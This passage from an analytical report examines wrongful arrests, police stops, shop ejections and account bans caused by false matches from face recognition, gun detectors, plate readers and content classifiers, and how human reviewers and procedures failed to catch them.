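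The man in the McDonald's seems to have ordered through an app, so the restaurant may have had his phone number or payment details. If he was a regular customer, older footage might have shown him more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe that the police asked for neither the order details nor the older footage. Bank records cleared Lipps once somebody looked at them. Neither check required knowing how face recognition works, and the bank records would have helped even if the software had been right about the photograph.

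Dillon and Lipps would not have needed to be cleared if a face search had not picked them out. Neither had any known connection to the place of the crime. The Pinellas database alone held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and a search of that size can find a close look-alike hundreds of miles from the crime, whereas an informant would more often name someone local. The match may also have made the investigation worse. If Dillon's allegations are true, the investigator had the contrary evidence and relied on the match anyway, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

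It is hard to be sure that the machine was the cause, though, because a single case has no comparison group. An investigator who had received Dillon's name from a confident caller might have ignored the same evidence, and in the experiments people followed human and machine advice about equally.

The departments' rules were also part of the problem. Jacksonville Beach told its officers to treat matches as leads and to act on "the agency's own identity determination", but according to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint*, it never specified what that required. An officer could reasonably have thought a line-up was enough. The problem also extended beyond one careless officer. The sergeant who reported the 93% match worked for Sheriff Waters. The same office arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, after a false match that Biometric Update puts at 85%, and held him for nearly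 three months.

Responsibility was also spread across several agencies. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged "solely" to the prosecutors. Fargo's lawyers stress that other agencies ran the searches, and Zibolski pointed out that prosecutors and a judge had approved the warrant. When several people handle a match, each can assume that someone else has checked it, as Fargo's detectives did with the security pictures.

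Poor investigation is therefore a good explanation of why these false leads ended in arrests, but not of why the police were investigating these people. More accurate software would put fewer innocent people under suspicion, and better investigation would clear more innocent suspects, like the supermarket manager, before they were arrested.

### How many cases are known

Published counts of these cases rose quickly in 2026. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* called Lipps at least the ninth American jailed this way, while in KVRR's *ACLU says police need to put in more work to their investigations*, the ACLU apparently counted her as the twelfth. By June the ACLU counted at least 14 cases since 2019, and in July Dillon's lawyers referred to 15 known cases.

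Most of this growth came from old arrests that had only just become public, or from differences in what people counted. Besides Dillon, the complaint names these people:

| Person | Where police used the match | Arrest | Publicly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 |
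| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland (arrested in Oklahoma) | June 2021 | April 2026 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland | March 2022 | February 2023 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Louisiana (arrested in Georgia) | November 2022 | January 2023 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 |
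| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | August 2025 |
| Angela Lipps | North Dakota (arrested in Tennessee) | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville (arrested in North Carolina) | Not given | June 2026 |
| Willie Allen Lynch | Jacksonville | 2015 | Not given |

Eleven of these cases since 2019 were public by the end of March 2026. Adding Dillon makes 12, which fits the ACLU's count that month. Kimberlee Williams and Richardson bring the total to 14, and Lynch brings it to 15. Lynch's case is the least certain, because he maintained that the match was false but couldn't get enough information about the system to challenge it properly. The count of nine may have come from a less complete list.

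Even a count of 15 is too low. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit go ahead in November 2026. The list also leaves out Killinger and Kylese Perryman, a Minnesota man whose lawsuit the ACLU of Minnesota describes. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a woman named Crutchfield is suing over a January 2024 arrest in Detroit. Her lawyer only came to believe that police had used face recognition after a public-records request produced a mostly blacked-out report mentioning a "database search". Other people may never find out that a face recognition search led to their arrest.

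More cases will probably emerge from years that now appear to have few. Of the 12 people whose arrest and publicity dates are both in the table, half had cases that became public at least eleven months after the arrest. The delay was more than three years for Gatlin and nearly five for Kimberlee Williams.

The known cases can't show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, because that also depends on how many searches police ran. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be one in 100,000 searches if police had run 1.5 million, but one in 1,000 if they had run 15,000. A list of mistakes also leaves out every search that helped police find the right person, so it can't be used to weigh the harm against the crimes solved.

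The cases are probably not typical of the mistakes either. Dillon's work and Lipps's bank records gave them unusually good alibis, and their distance from the crime made their innocence easier to believe. Someone who lived near the bank and had spent the day home alone would have found it much harder to get charges dropped, and might have accepted a plea deal. The list may therefore overrepresent people who lived far from the crime.

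### The racial pattern

Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that most of the people known to have been misidentified in the United States are Black. The problem isn't limited to Black people, since police in Dillon's case had described the man in the McDonald's as white.

One possible cause of these arrests is the higher false-match rates that NIST found for some groups. Another is that white officers and witnesses may have difficulty telling Black faces apart.

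A gap could arise even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. If police ran twice as many searches for Black suspects as for white ones, in a gallery with twice as many Black faces as white ones, each search for a Black suspect would return about twice as many look-alikes. Searches for Black suspects would then produce about four times as many false candidates in total. A gallery of arrest photographs would be skewed this way wherever police had arrested Black people more often. The mostly white gallery in the Australian passport study seems to have had the opposite effect.

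Fifteen or twenty cases are too few to separate these causes, especially when lawyers and journalists have chosen which ones to pursue. A police department could start by recording the race of the person in each search picture, the make-up of the gallery and what happened to each candidate. It could then compare how often searches for Black and white suspects led to the wrong person, and at which step officers caught or missed the mistake.

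## Case reports from gun detectors, plate readers, shops and immigration checks

Police in Jacksonville Beach and Fargo had weeks or months to check a face match before anyone made an arrest. Officers who respond to a gun or stolen-car alert have minutes, and they may arrive with their guns drawn. Shop staff and immigration officers often have to decide on the spot too.

### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four boys were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a program that scans the school's camera footage for objects resembling firearms, flagged what Allen was holding. The boys later sued, and they claim that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The company's monitoring staff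 looked at the alert and passed it on.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from the lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
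| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7.21 pm | The police send officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

According to the complaint, as summarised in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained all four but searched only one. After police found no weapon, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, which "would have been a real problem".

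### How the cancellation got lost

The district's procedure required its safety staff to validate or cancel each alert, and to notify the police only if they validated it. Principals received alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed, and had no part in deciding whether to call the police.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news site, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation notice. The principal said she noticed it only after she tried to reach the safety staff and the police told her the school grounds were clear.

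The boys' lawsuit describes the same call differently. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the suit says the principal overrode the cancellation. She would have put the software's label above the judgement of three reviewers if she had read the cancellation before calling. If she missed it, she reacted as many people would to a picture of a possible gun. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says she wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. That would suggest she was being cautious and had not simply believed the machine.

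Her doubt, if she expressed it, didn't reach the officers on patrol. Three reviewers had ruled out a possible gun, but the officers were responding to what the district described as a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The lawsuit says the officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Looking might not have settled the matter, since Omnilert maintains that the image closely resembled a gun, but the reviewers had needed only about two minutes to decide that it didn't show one.

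Fifteen people had received the original alert, and ten of them worked for the police department. The system sent the cancellation to the same recipients, so some people in the police department knew the alert was false before the precinct sent anyone, but the people sending the cars didn't have that information. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the Inspector General also warned that the school district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

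### Whether the system worked as intended

In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, Omnilert says its system "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. Myriam Rogers, the district's superintendent at the time, said much the same. They have a good case for the first two minutes, since a detector that flags anything resembling a gun will raise false alarms, and the reviewers caught this one quickly.

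But the design itself was bad, because the system sent the alert to people who had no role in judging it and announced the cancellation in a separate text that was easy to miss. Omnilert came closer to admitting this after the boys sued in November 2026, when it told WMAR-2 News that it was truly sorry for their fear and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

The company also said that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. Its software was in use at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. An injured student is suing Omnilert, alleging that the software failed to detect the handgun before the shooting. A stricter threshold would make false alarms like the one at Kenwood less likely but would increase the risk of missing a real gun. No threshold helps if the camera can't see the weapon.

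The lawsuit over Kenwood claims that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. The Inspector General found only that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. Matthews points out that some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. So out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

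The boys' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county gets 12 false positives a day. Spread evenly over its 165 schools, that is about one per school every two weeks. The central safety staff therefore see false alarms every day and can learn what they look like. A principal sees far fewer, and at that rate would wait about four years or more for an alert that needed the police. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but The Banner reports that the investigators couldn't confirm this because the district provided no attendance records.

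The Inspector General found no bias in the software, which reportedly analyzes objects and movement, not race. The investigators concluded that Allen's hand position, not the bag alone, had triggered the alert. Software that doesn't analyze race can still raise more false alarms about one group, for example if it detects objects less accurately against darker skin or in the poorer lighting of some schools. Comparing false alarms across groups would be better evidence. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software can answer.

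The Inspector General recommended sending alerts to fewer people, having staff use Omnilert's app so everyone sees an alert in the same format, and holding district training twice a year. In the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, the boys' lawyers go further, asking that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. Their proposal addresses the error more directly, because it would have stopped the police cars even if the principal had made the same call. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's claims.

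### Parkville High School

Less than three weeks after the Kenwood stop, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students on a Friday evening while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

The district's procedure allows a call to the police only after safety staff have validated an alert. Unless somebody bypassed the procedure again, the Parkville reviewers either thought the object was a gun or couldn't rule one out. Searching a building is a reasonable response to that doubt, because it alarms students for an evening but doesn't require anyone to point a gun at a particular child.

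### Number-plate readers

A plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate into text and checks it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. It can misread a character, or read the plate correctly but match it to a different vehicle with the same number.

Denise Green was driving her Lexus through San Francisco one night in 2009 when a police camera misread a 3 on her plate as a 7, which matched the plate of a stolen grey truck. The photograph was too blurry to read, and the officers in the camera car, who were busy with another suspect, passed the alert on by radio. A sergeant followed Green and stopped her without reading the whole plate himself. Several officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her while she was on her knees.

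San Francisco police were supposed to confirm a plate by eye before a stop. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court reversed a ruling for the city and said that a jury could find the stop unreasonable. The sergeant, like Fargo's detectives, had wrongly assumed that colleagues had done the check, so he was relying on them as much as on a camera.

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam's SUV because its plate number matched that of a stolen vehicle. The plate reader had apparently read the number correctly, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana, and Gilliam's SUV had Colorado plates. Officers ordered Gilliam and four girls, aged 6 to 17, out of the car at gunpoint, made the girls lie face down in a car park and handcuffed two of them. The city agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million to settle Gilliam's lawsuit.

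The type of vehicle isn't a perfect check, because thieves sometimes put a stolen plate on another car. Green's Lexus could in principle have had the truck's plate on it, and only reading the plate could rule that out. In Gilliam's case the name of the state was enough, because a stolen Montana plate is still a Montana plate when a thief moves it to another vehicle.

### A face match against a birth certificate

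US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government pictures and returns the details of a possible match.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen. Thompson is a critic of the agency and was relaying what officials had told him, so his account is weaker evidence than a written instruction would be. But it is specific, and it describes what the agency told its overseers in Congress.

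The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and said that it uses a high matching threshold. A high threshold reduces false matches, but it doesn't address Thompson's point about what happens to people who are still falsely matched. Even a correct match doesn't settle a person's nationality, because the record the app finds may be out of date, for instance if the person has since become a citizen.

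A birth certificate can also be forged or borrowed, so an officer shouldn't always believe it. But the alleged rule removes the choice the Reno officer had when he doubted Jason Killinger's driving licence.

404 Media has also reported court testimony about a woman whom immigration officers detained in Oregon. An officer photographed her twice with the app, and it produced two different names, at least one of which was wrong. The case shows that the app makes mistakes in the field, but it isn't an example of the rule being applied, since an officer can't treat two conflicting identities as definitive.

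Illinois and Chicago included the app in a wider lawsuit against the department in January 2026, and said it had been used for more than 100,000 scans. Even a false-match rate of one in 1,000 would mean more than 100 false matches. Nobody outside the government can check the real rate, because they would need to know who the scanned people were.

### Customers in shops

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition recklessly. From 2012 to 2020 the chain used the technology in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid built its watchlist partly from low-quality pictures, never properly tested the system's accuracy and didn't adequately warn staff about false matches.

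One entry on the watchlist produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. No one could have visited them all, so anybody who saw the alerts together would have known that most were false. But an employee in Philadelphia saw only the alert there. Staff acted on some of these alerts by asking customers to leave.

In other cases, employees could see evidence that the match was wrong. Staff called the police on a Black customer after the system matched her to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". An employee in another shop stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The first case is a very clear example of deference, because anyone who compared the two faces probably wouldn't have made the mistake without the system. But prejudice may also have contributed, as it seemed to in the experiment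 on predictions about teachers.

Rite Aid said it disagreed with the FTC's allegations and had ended the programme years earlier. It accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Facewatch, a service used in British shops, alerts staff when somebody on a shared watchlist walks in. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Elephant and Castle, London, told Warren Rajah to leave after an alert, although he wasn't on the watchlist. Sainsbury's apologised and said its staff had approached the wrong person. If so, the software had correctly identified somebody else in the shop, and a more accurate system would not have protected Rajah. He had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport to find out what had happened.

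Staff at two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester made Danielle Horan leave in 2025 after facial recognition software matched her to a watchlist. The match was correct, but she was on the list because someone had wrongly accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls, which she had paid for. The software repeated a human error, as it did with the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's hash bank. Comparing her face with the stored picture would not have revealed the mistake, because the picture was of her.

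### A Dutch fine for scratching one's head

Dutch police use roadside cameras that photograph drivers and flag those who seem to be holding a phone. A person looks at each flagged picture before a fine goes out. Tim Hansen received a €380 fine this way, but when he looked up the photograph, he saw himself scratching his head with an empty hand.

Hansen, who works with similar technology, suggested that the software may have learned to rely on the position of the hand if its training pictures showed many drivers with a phone at their ear but few with an empty hand there. This explanation is plausible, though he had no access to the training data.

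The case report doesn't explain why the reviewer agreed. Without a test in which reviewers can't see which images the camera flagged, nobody can tell whether this reviewer trusted the flag or independently mistook a raised hand for a phone.

### Sorting the cases

These cases can be sorted by the four ways in which a wrong label prevails, though some fit only on certain assumptions.

| How the label prevailed | Cases |
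|---|---|
| A reviewer deferred to it or made the same mistake | Rite Aid; the Dutch fine; Parkville, if staff validated the alert |
| A correction didn't reach the people who acted | Kenwood, if the principal missed the cancellation |
| A rule put it above other evidence | Mobile Fortify, if Thompson's account is right |
| Nobody made the check that would have exposed it | The plate-reader stops in San Francisco and Aurora |

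In the British shop cases, the software doesn't seem to have been wrong. At Sainsbury's, it seems to have flagged the right person, but staff mistook another man for him. Home Bargains staff acted on a correct match, but the accusation behind it was false.

The plate-reader stops are also borderline, because officers were present and could have checked for themselves. In the Dutch case, by contrast, the reviewer had the picture on screen and had to judge it.

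## Case reports of account bans and false reports of child abuse

The Dutch reviewer could have caught the mistake by looking more closely, because the photograph showed an empty hand. But whether a photograph of a naked child is innocent can depend on who took it and why, which the picture doesn't show. Platforms close accounts over such photographs and report the account holders to the authorities.

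### A photograph for the doctor

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark. In February 2021 his son's penis was swollen, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. Mark took some with his phone, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the problem. The phone also copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs, citing "harmful content".

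Under Google's procedure, a human moderator checks whether a flagged picture meets the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. If the moderator thinks it does, Google locks the account, searches it for more such material and reports the user to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house run by NCMEC. Reviewers also picked out a six-month-old video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

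San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his messages, searches and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to reach Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address were both from Google and had stopped working when it banned him. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December, ten months after the ban.

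Mark had appealed to Google at once and explained the infection. Google refused within days and gave no reason. He appealed again with the police report, but that appeal failed too. According to Mark, the investigator said he couldn't help with Google. Mark decided against suing, which would have cost about $7,000. Cassio, a father in Houston, had a similar experience. Police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the paediatrician, but he never got his account back either. Google said it stood by both decisions.

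Google's moderator may not have deferred to the classifier. The Times reporter saw Mark's photographs and found the flag understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. A moderator might have judged them the same way without a label. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions, and said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. But Mark's son had a swelling, which a reviewer who had never seen him healthy could easily miss.

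The refused appeals are harder to defend, because Google had Mark's explanation by then and later had the police's conclusion too. A finding of no crime doesn't settle whether somebody broke a company's own rules. But both families had sent the pictures to a doctor, and although an abuser could claim the same, Google could have asked for proof. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suspected that Google found it easier to turn such parents away than to decide what parents may photograph.

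### How a classifier's mistakes differ from a hash match

Mark's photographs are very unlikely to have triggered a hash match, because PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, compares uploads with known abuse images, and nobody had catalogued his. The classifier Google introduced in 2018 looks for uncatalogued abuse images, so it can help police find children they don't know about, but it has to classify new pictures by their appearance.

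A wrong entry in a hash bank affects everybody who shares one picture, as with the Colombian police cartoon, and deleting the entry stops the harm. A classifier's mistakes affect people who have each taken a different picture, so there is no single entry to delete. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 10 million harmless photographs would flag 500 family pictures in a scan of 5 billion. Developers can reduce these mistakes by raising the threshold, which misses more abuse, or by training the classifier on more harmless examples. Google had already trained its classifier on harmless pictures to avoid flagging, for example, babies in the bath.

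A classifier's mistake can also lead to an error in a hash bank, because CyberTipline staff add new abuse images to the list that companies use for scanning. Mark's wife deleted the photographs from her iPhone because she was afraid Apple would flag her. The Concentrix audit suggests that few such errors remain on NCMEC's list. Even so, both fathers' sons were among the 4,260 potential new victims that the CyberTipline reported to the authorities in 2021.

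The CyberTipline received 29.3 million reports that year and had 40 analysts. Opening every report would have meant about 2,000 a day for each analyst. The analysts concentrate on previously unseen images, since those may show a child who is still in danger. A family photograph that a classifier has wrongly flagged is also previously unseen, so it may get more attention than a well-known abuse image.

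### Meta's bans in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 many Facebook and Instagram users began to complain that Meta had wrongly banned them, often for child sexual exploitation. More than 100 had contacted the BBC by July, and more than 500 by the time its article *Angry, confused and worried about police* appeared in August. North American broadcasters found similar cases, including that of a disc jockey in Calgary whom CTV News (2025) interviewed. Meta had accused everyone in this table of breaking its child-exploitation rules. The BBC changed the names of the first four.

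| User | Result of the appeal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| David, Aberdeen | Permanent ban | Account restored within hours of a BBC enquiry, after a month |
| Faisal, London | Permanent ban within minutes | Account restored about five hours after a BBC enquiry |
| Lucia, Austin | Not reported | Account restored about seven hours after a BBC enquiry |
| Ryan, London | Ban confirmed, reportedly by a human moderator | Account restored with an apology, then banned again |
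| Talon Doak, Calgary | No answer in about 130 days | Still banned when CTV reported |

The quick reversals suggest that staff at Meta could recognise a mistake within hours of a journalist pointing it out. Meta may have restored some accounts just to avoid bad publicity, but it told David, Faisal and Ryan that it had got their cases wrong. The ordinary appeal process had not brought these cases to anyone who would correct them.

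A rejection within minutes looks automated, though a person working quickly could also have issued it. Ryan's case suggests that human review wouldn't have been enough. The BBC understands that a moderator double-checked his account in June and concluded that he had broken the rule. At the end of July, Meta told him he had done nothing wrong. The moderator may have deferred to the label or made the same mistake independently, but nobody outside Meta knows what evidence the moderator saw.

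Users also couldn't contest the evidence, because Meta told them which rule they had allegedly broken but not which post was at issue. Lucia wondered whether the software had mistaken her and a friend, both 21 and wearing bikini tops, for children. There may have been no offending picture, since Meta told the BBC that it also looks for suspicious behaviour, such as adults repeatedly searching for harmful terms or being reported by teenagers. Carolina Are, who studies social media at Northumbria University, suggested that new wording in Meta's guidelines might have played a part, but this can't explain the bans on David and Faisal in early June, because the first of Meta's three changes to its child-exploitation policy that year came on 17 July.

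One label could shut down several linked accounts. ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025) describes a children's intensive-care nurse whose boyfriend lost the page for his building business because her email address was connected to it. Some users paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, but still couldn't recover their accounts.

A user may also be wrongly blamed for material that was correctly labeled. According to The Next Web, hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and she then lost the accounts over alleged child-exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, a more accurate classifier would still have flagged her account, and only evidence about who controlled it could have cleared her.

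Meta admitted a problem with wrongful bans of Facebook groups in June 2025, but said it was not aware of a spike in mistaken account suspensions. The chair of a South Korean parliamentary committee said Meta had acknowledged possible wrongful suspensions in that country. Complaints can increase without a rise in the error rate if a company bans more people. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If only 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta would have wrongly accused the holders of 6,350 accounts.

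Complaints don't show how many bans were mistaken. Tens of thousands of people have signed a petition about the bans, but anyone can sign, and some people who deserved a ban will also protest. The press also covers only a selection of cases, although the reversals show that at least some of the complaints were justified.

The complaints continued in 2026. In March, Meta accused Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, of fraud and threatened to delete her accounts. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Meta blamed its older tools for such bans. In Baltimore, a tutor and a student whom Meta had accused of child exploitation got their accounts back after WMAR-2 News contacted the company. When the student asked what she had done, Meta said it couldn't tell her for "privacy and security reasons".

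### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board had no authority to hear appeals from banned users, but Meta can refer cases to it, and in January 2026 the Board accepted its first case about a permanent ban. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board agreed with Meta that these were credible threats and upheld the ban.

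The case therefore provides no evidence of how often Meta bans innocent people. The account holder's posts were clearly visible, and specialists at Meta had reviewed them. But more than 750 people sent comments, many about their own bans, and the Board used the decision to criticise the wider system.

It found that Meta bans most accounts after repeated strikes, but can ban one immediately for a single very serious violation. Meta gives five strikes as the threshold for a 30-day restriction on one page and ten on another. Instagram's only penalty between a warning and a permanent ban is to stop a user from broadcasting live. Meta had imposed this penalty on the account in the case ten times, with no apparent effect on its posts.

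The Board also noted complaints that Meta had rejected appeals "within moments of submission". It called these reports anecdotal, but said many seemed to involve the rules under which one violation is enough. It wrote that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. The second check would then repeat the mistakes of the first.

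Meta had also been slow to act on the real threats. It reviewed the bullseye posts and closed the dangerous account only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. David and Faisal similarly needed the BBC's help to get their harmless accounts reopened.

The Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms. Some news reports called these recommendations, but the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Under these principles, platforms should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, and keep this information available to them after a ban. Platforms should also let users appeal in writing, have people review borderline cases first, and publish how many accounts they close for a single violation and under which rule.

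Meta welcomed the decision and said it would respond after reviewing it, according to AndroGuider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026). WMAR-2 News reported that Meta had 60 days to answer the Board's recommendations. That deadline applies to formal recommendations, so Meta may not have had to answer these principles.

### Discord's missing "unban"

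In July 2026 the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts since May. Its software flags uploads that match or resemble known harmful material. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists chessboards, spreadsheets and game images among the harmless pictures the software flagged. In GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributes about 200 bans on one weekend to grid-like images and about 8,000 earlier bans to other harmless images.

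Similarity matching is prone to this kind of mistake because many systems reduce a picture to a coarse pattern of light and dark. Two unrelated grids can have nearly the same pattern, which may be what happened here.

A false match should only have paused the user's uploads while an employee looked at the picture, according to the Discord statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). A bug banned the account instead and stopped the ban from lifting automatically afterwards.

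Discord said in the same statement that a member of staff "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". That can't be literally true of these accounts, because they were banned before staff reviewed the content, and even the intended pause is an action taken before review. Discord probably meant that staff review a picture before deciding on a ban.

Windows Central's writer found it hard to imagine anyone looking at a Minecraft inventory and banning its owner, and perhaps nobody did. Discord's account implies that its reviewers cleared these pictures. If so, they judged correctly, and the bug kept their decisions from taking effect. The false alert at Kenwood High School went wrong in a similar way. Training Discord's reviewers would not have helped, but a daily count of accounts that staff had cleared and the system still banned could have exposed the bug in May. Discord said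 it had restored all the affected accounts, though a note that users attached to its post on X disputed this.

### What reaches the police

The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, receives reports that US platforms send through NCMEC. It received 205,728 in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law, according to a release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The share was about the same in 2023, at 89,336 of 180,287, based on figures from a parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2025) and a BKA leaflet. In 2020 there were only 55,635 reports, according to the leaflet.

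Some of the other 99,375 reports in 2024 may have been correct under American law or a platform's rules, even though they didn't describe a German crime. The figures also don't separate classifier flags from hash matches and users' complaints, so they can't be used to measure the accuracy of any one method. German police still had to sort through nearly one irrelevant report for every relevant one.

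Few reports led to a case for local police. heise online's *Sexual abuse* cites BKA president Holger Münch, who said his agency sent cases to the state authorities about 16,000 times. Several reports may concern the same person, and the police can't always trace a user. Münch said the police can currently identify a suspect from 75% of leads, and he expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to keep IP address records for three months. A report that doesn't lead to a case may therefore still describe real abuse.

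Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) report in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that New Mexico officials called many of Meta's tips "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed the federal reporting law for the excess reports. The testimony doesn't establish that AI produced the poor tips. But Sinha's explanation is plausible, since a company that fears the consequences of not reporting, and doesn't pay for the police's time, has good reason to report whenever it is in doubt.

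Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning of private messages, quotes a 2025 evaluation in which the European Commission called the available data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether such scanning is proportionate. Breyer treats this as a reason not to make the EU's temporary permission for scanning permanent, but it is equally a reason to doubt confident claims that scanning does more harm than good.

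### How many false accusations to accept

The argument for tolerating some false flags is that a missed picture of abuse may mean nobody looks for the child in it. OECD's *Instagram's AI Fails to Block Child Abuse Ads in India* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the BBC found Instagram had approved paid advertisements for child sexual abuse material in India. According to the German parliamentary paper, a considerable part of the detection of such crimes already depends on NCMEC's reports. Kate Klonick, a law professor who commented on Mark's case, thought most people would accept some false positives in exchange for finding abused children.

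This argument is strong when a flag leads to a competent and discreet check, but it weakens as the number of flags grows, because false flags can harm abused children as well as innocent parents. Suppose an officer can examine 100 reports a week, and the platform sends 100, of which 60 describe real abuse. The platform then lowers its threshold and sends 200, of which 80 do. If the officer can't tell which to open first, she will find about 40 real cases a week instead of 60. Better sorting can reduce this loss, and NCMEC's analysts put new images first.

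The harm to the accused depends on what the platform and the police do next. Mark and Cassio were each investigated and lost accounts they had used for about a decade or longer. The police had kept a copy of Mark's data, which he was trying to get. Klonick pointed out that a parent could lose custody. Ryan felt isolated and feared a visit from the police, while Faisal worried that the ban would show up in a background check. People are unlikely to discuss such an accusation openly, which makes wrongful accusations harder to count and easier for a company to ignore.

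An effective appeals process would reduce this harm without raising the threshold for flags, but it would also let some abusers back in. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 950 of them rightly, and everyone appeals. If reviewers restore 80% of the innocent users and 2% of the guilty, 40 innocent people and 19 abusers get their accounts back. Some people would reject that tradeoff, but reviewers could improve on it by considering evidence that the classifier never had, such as a doctor's messages, signs of hacking or the result of a police investigation.

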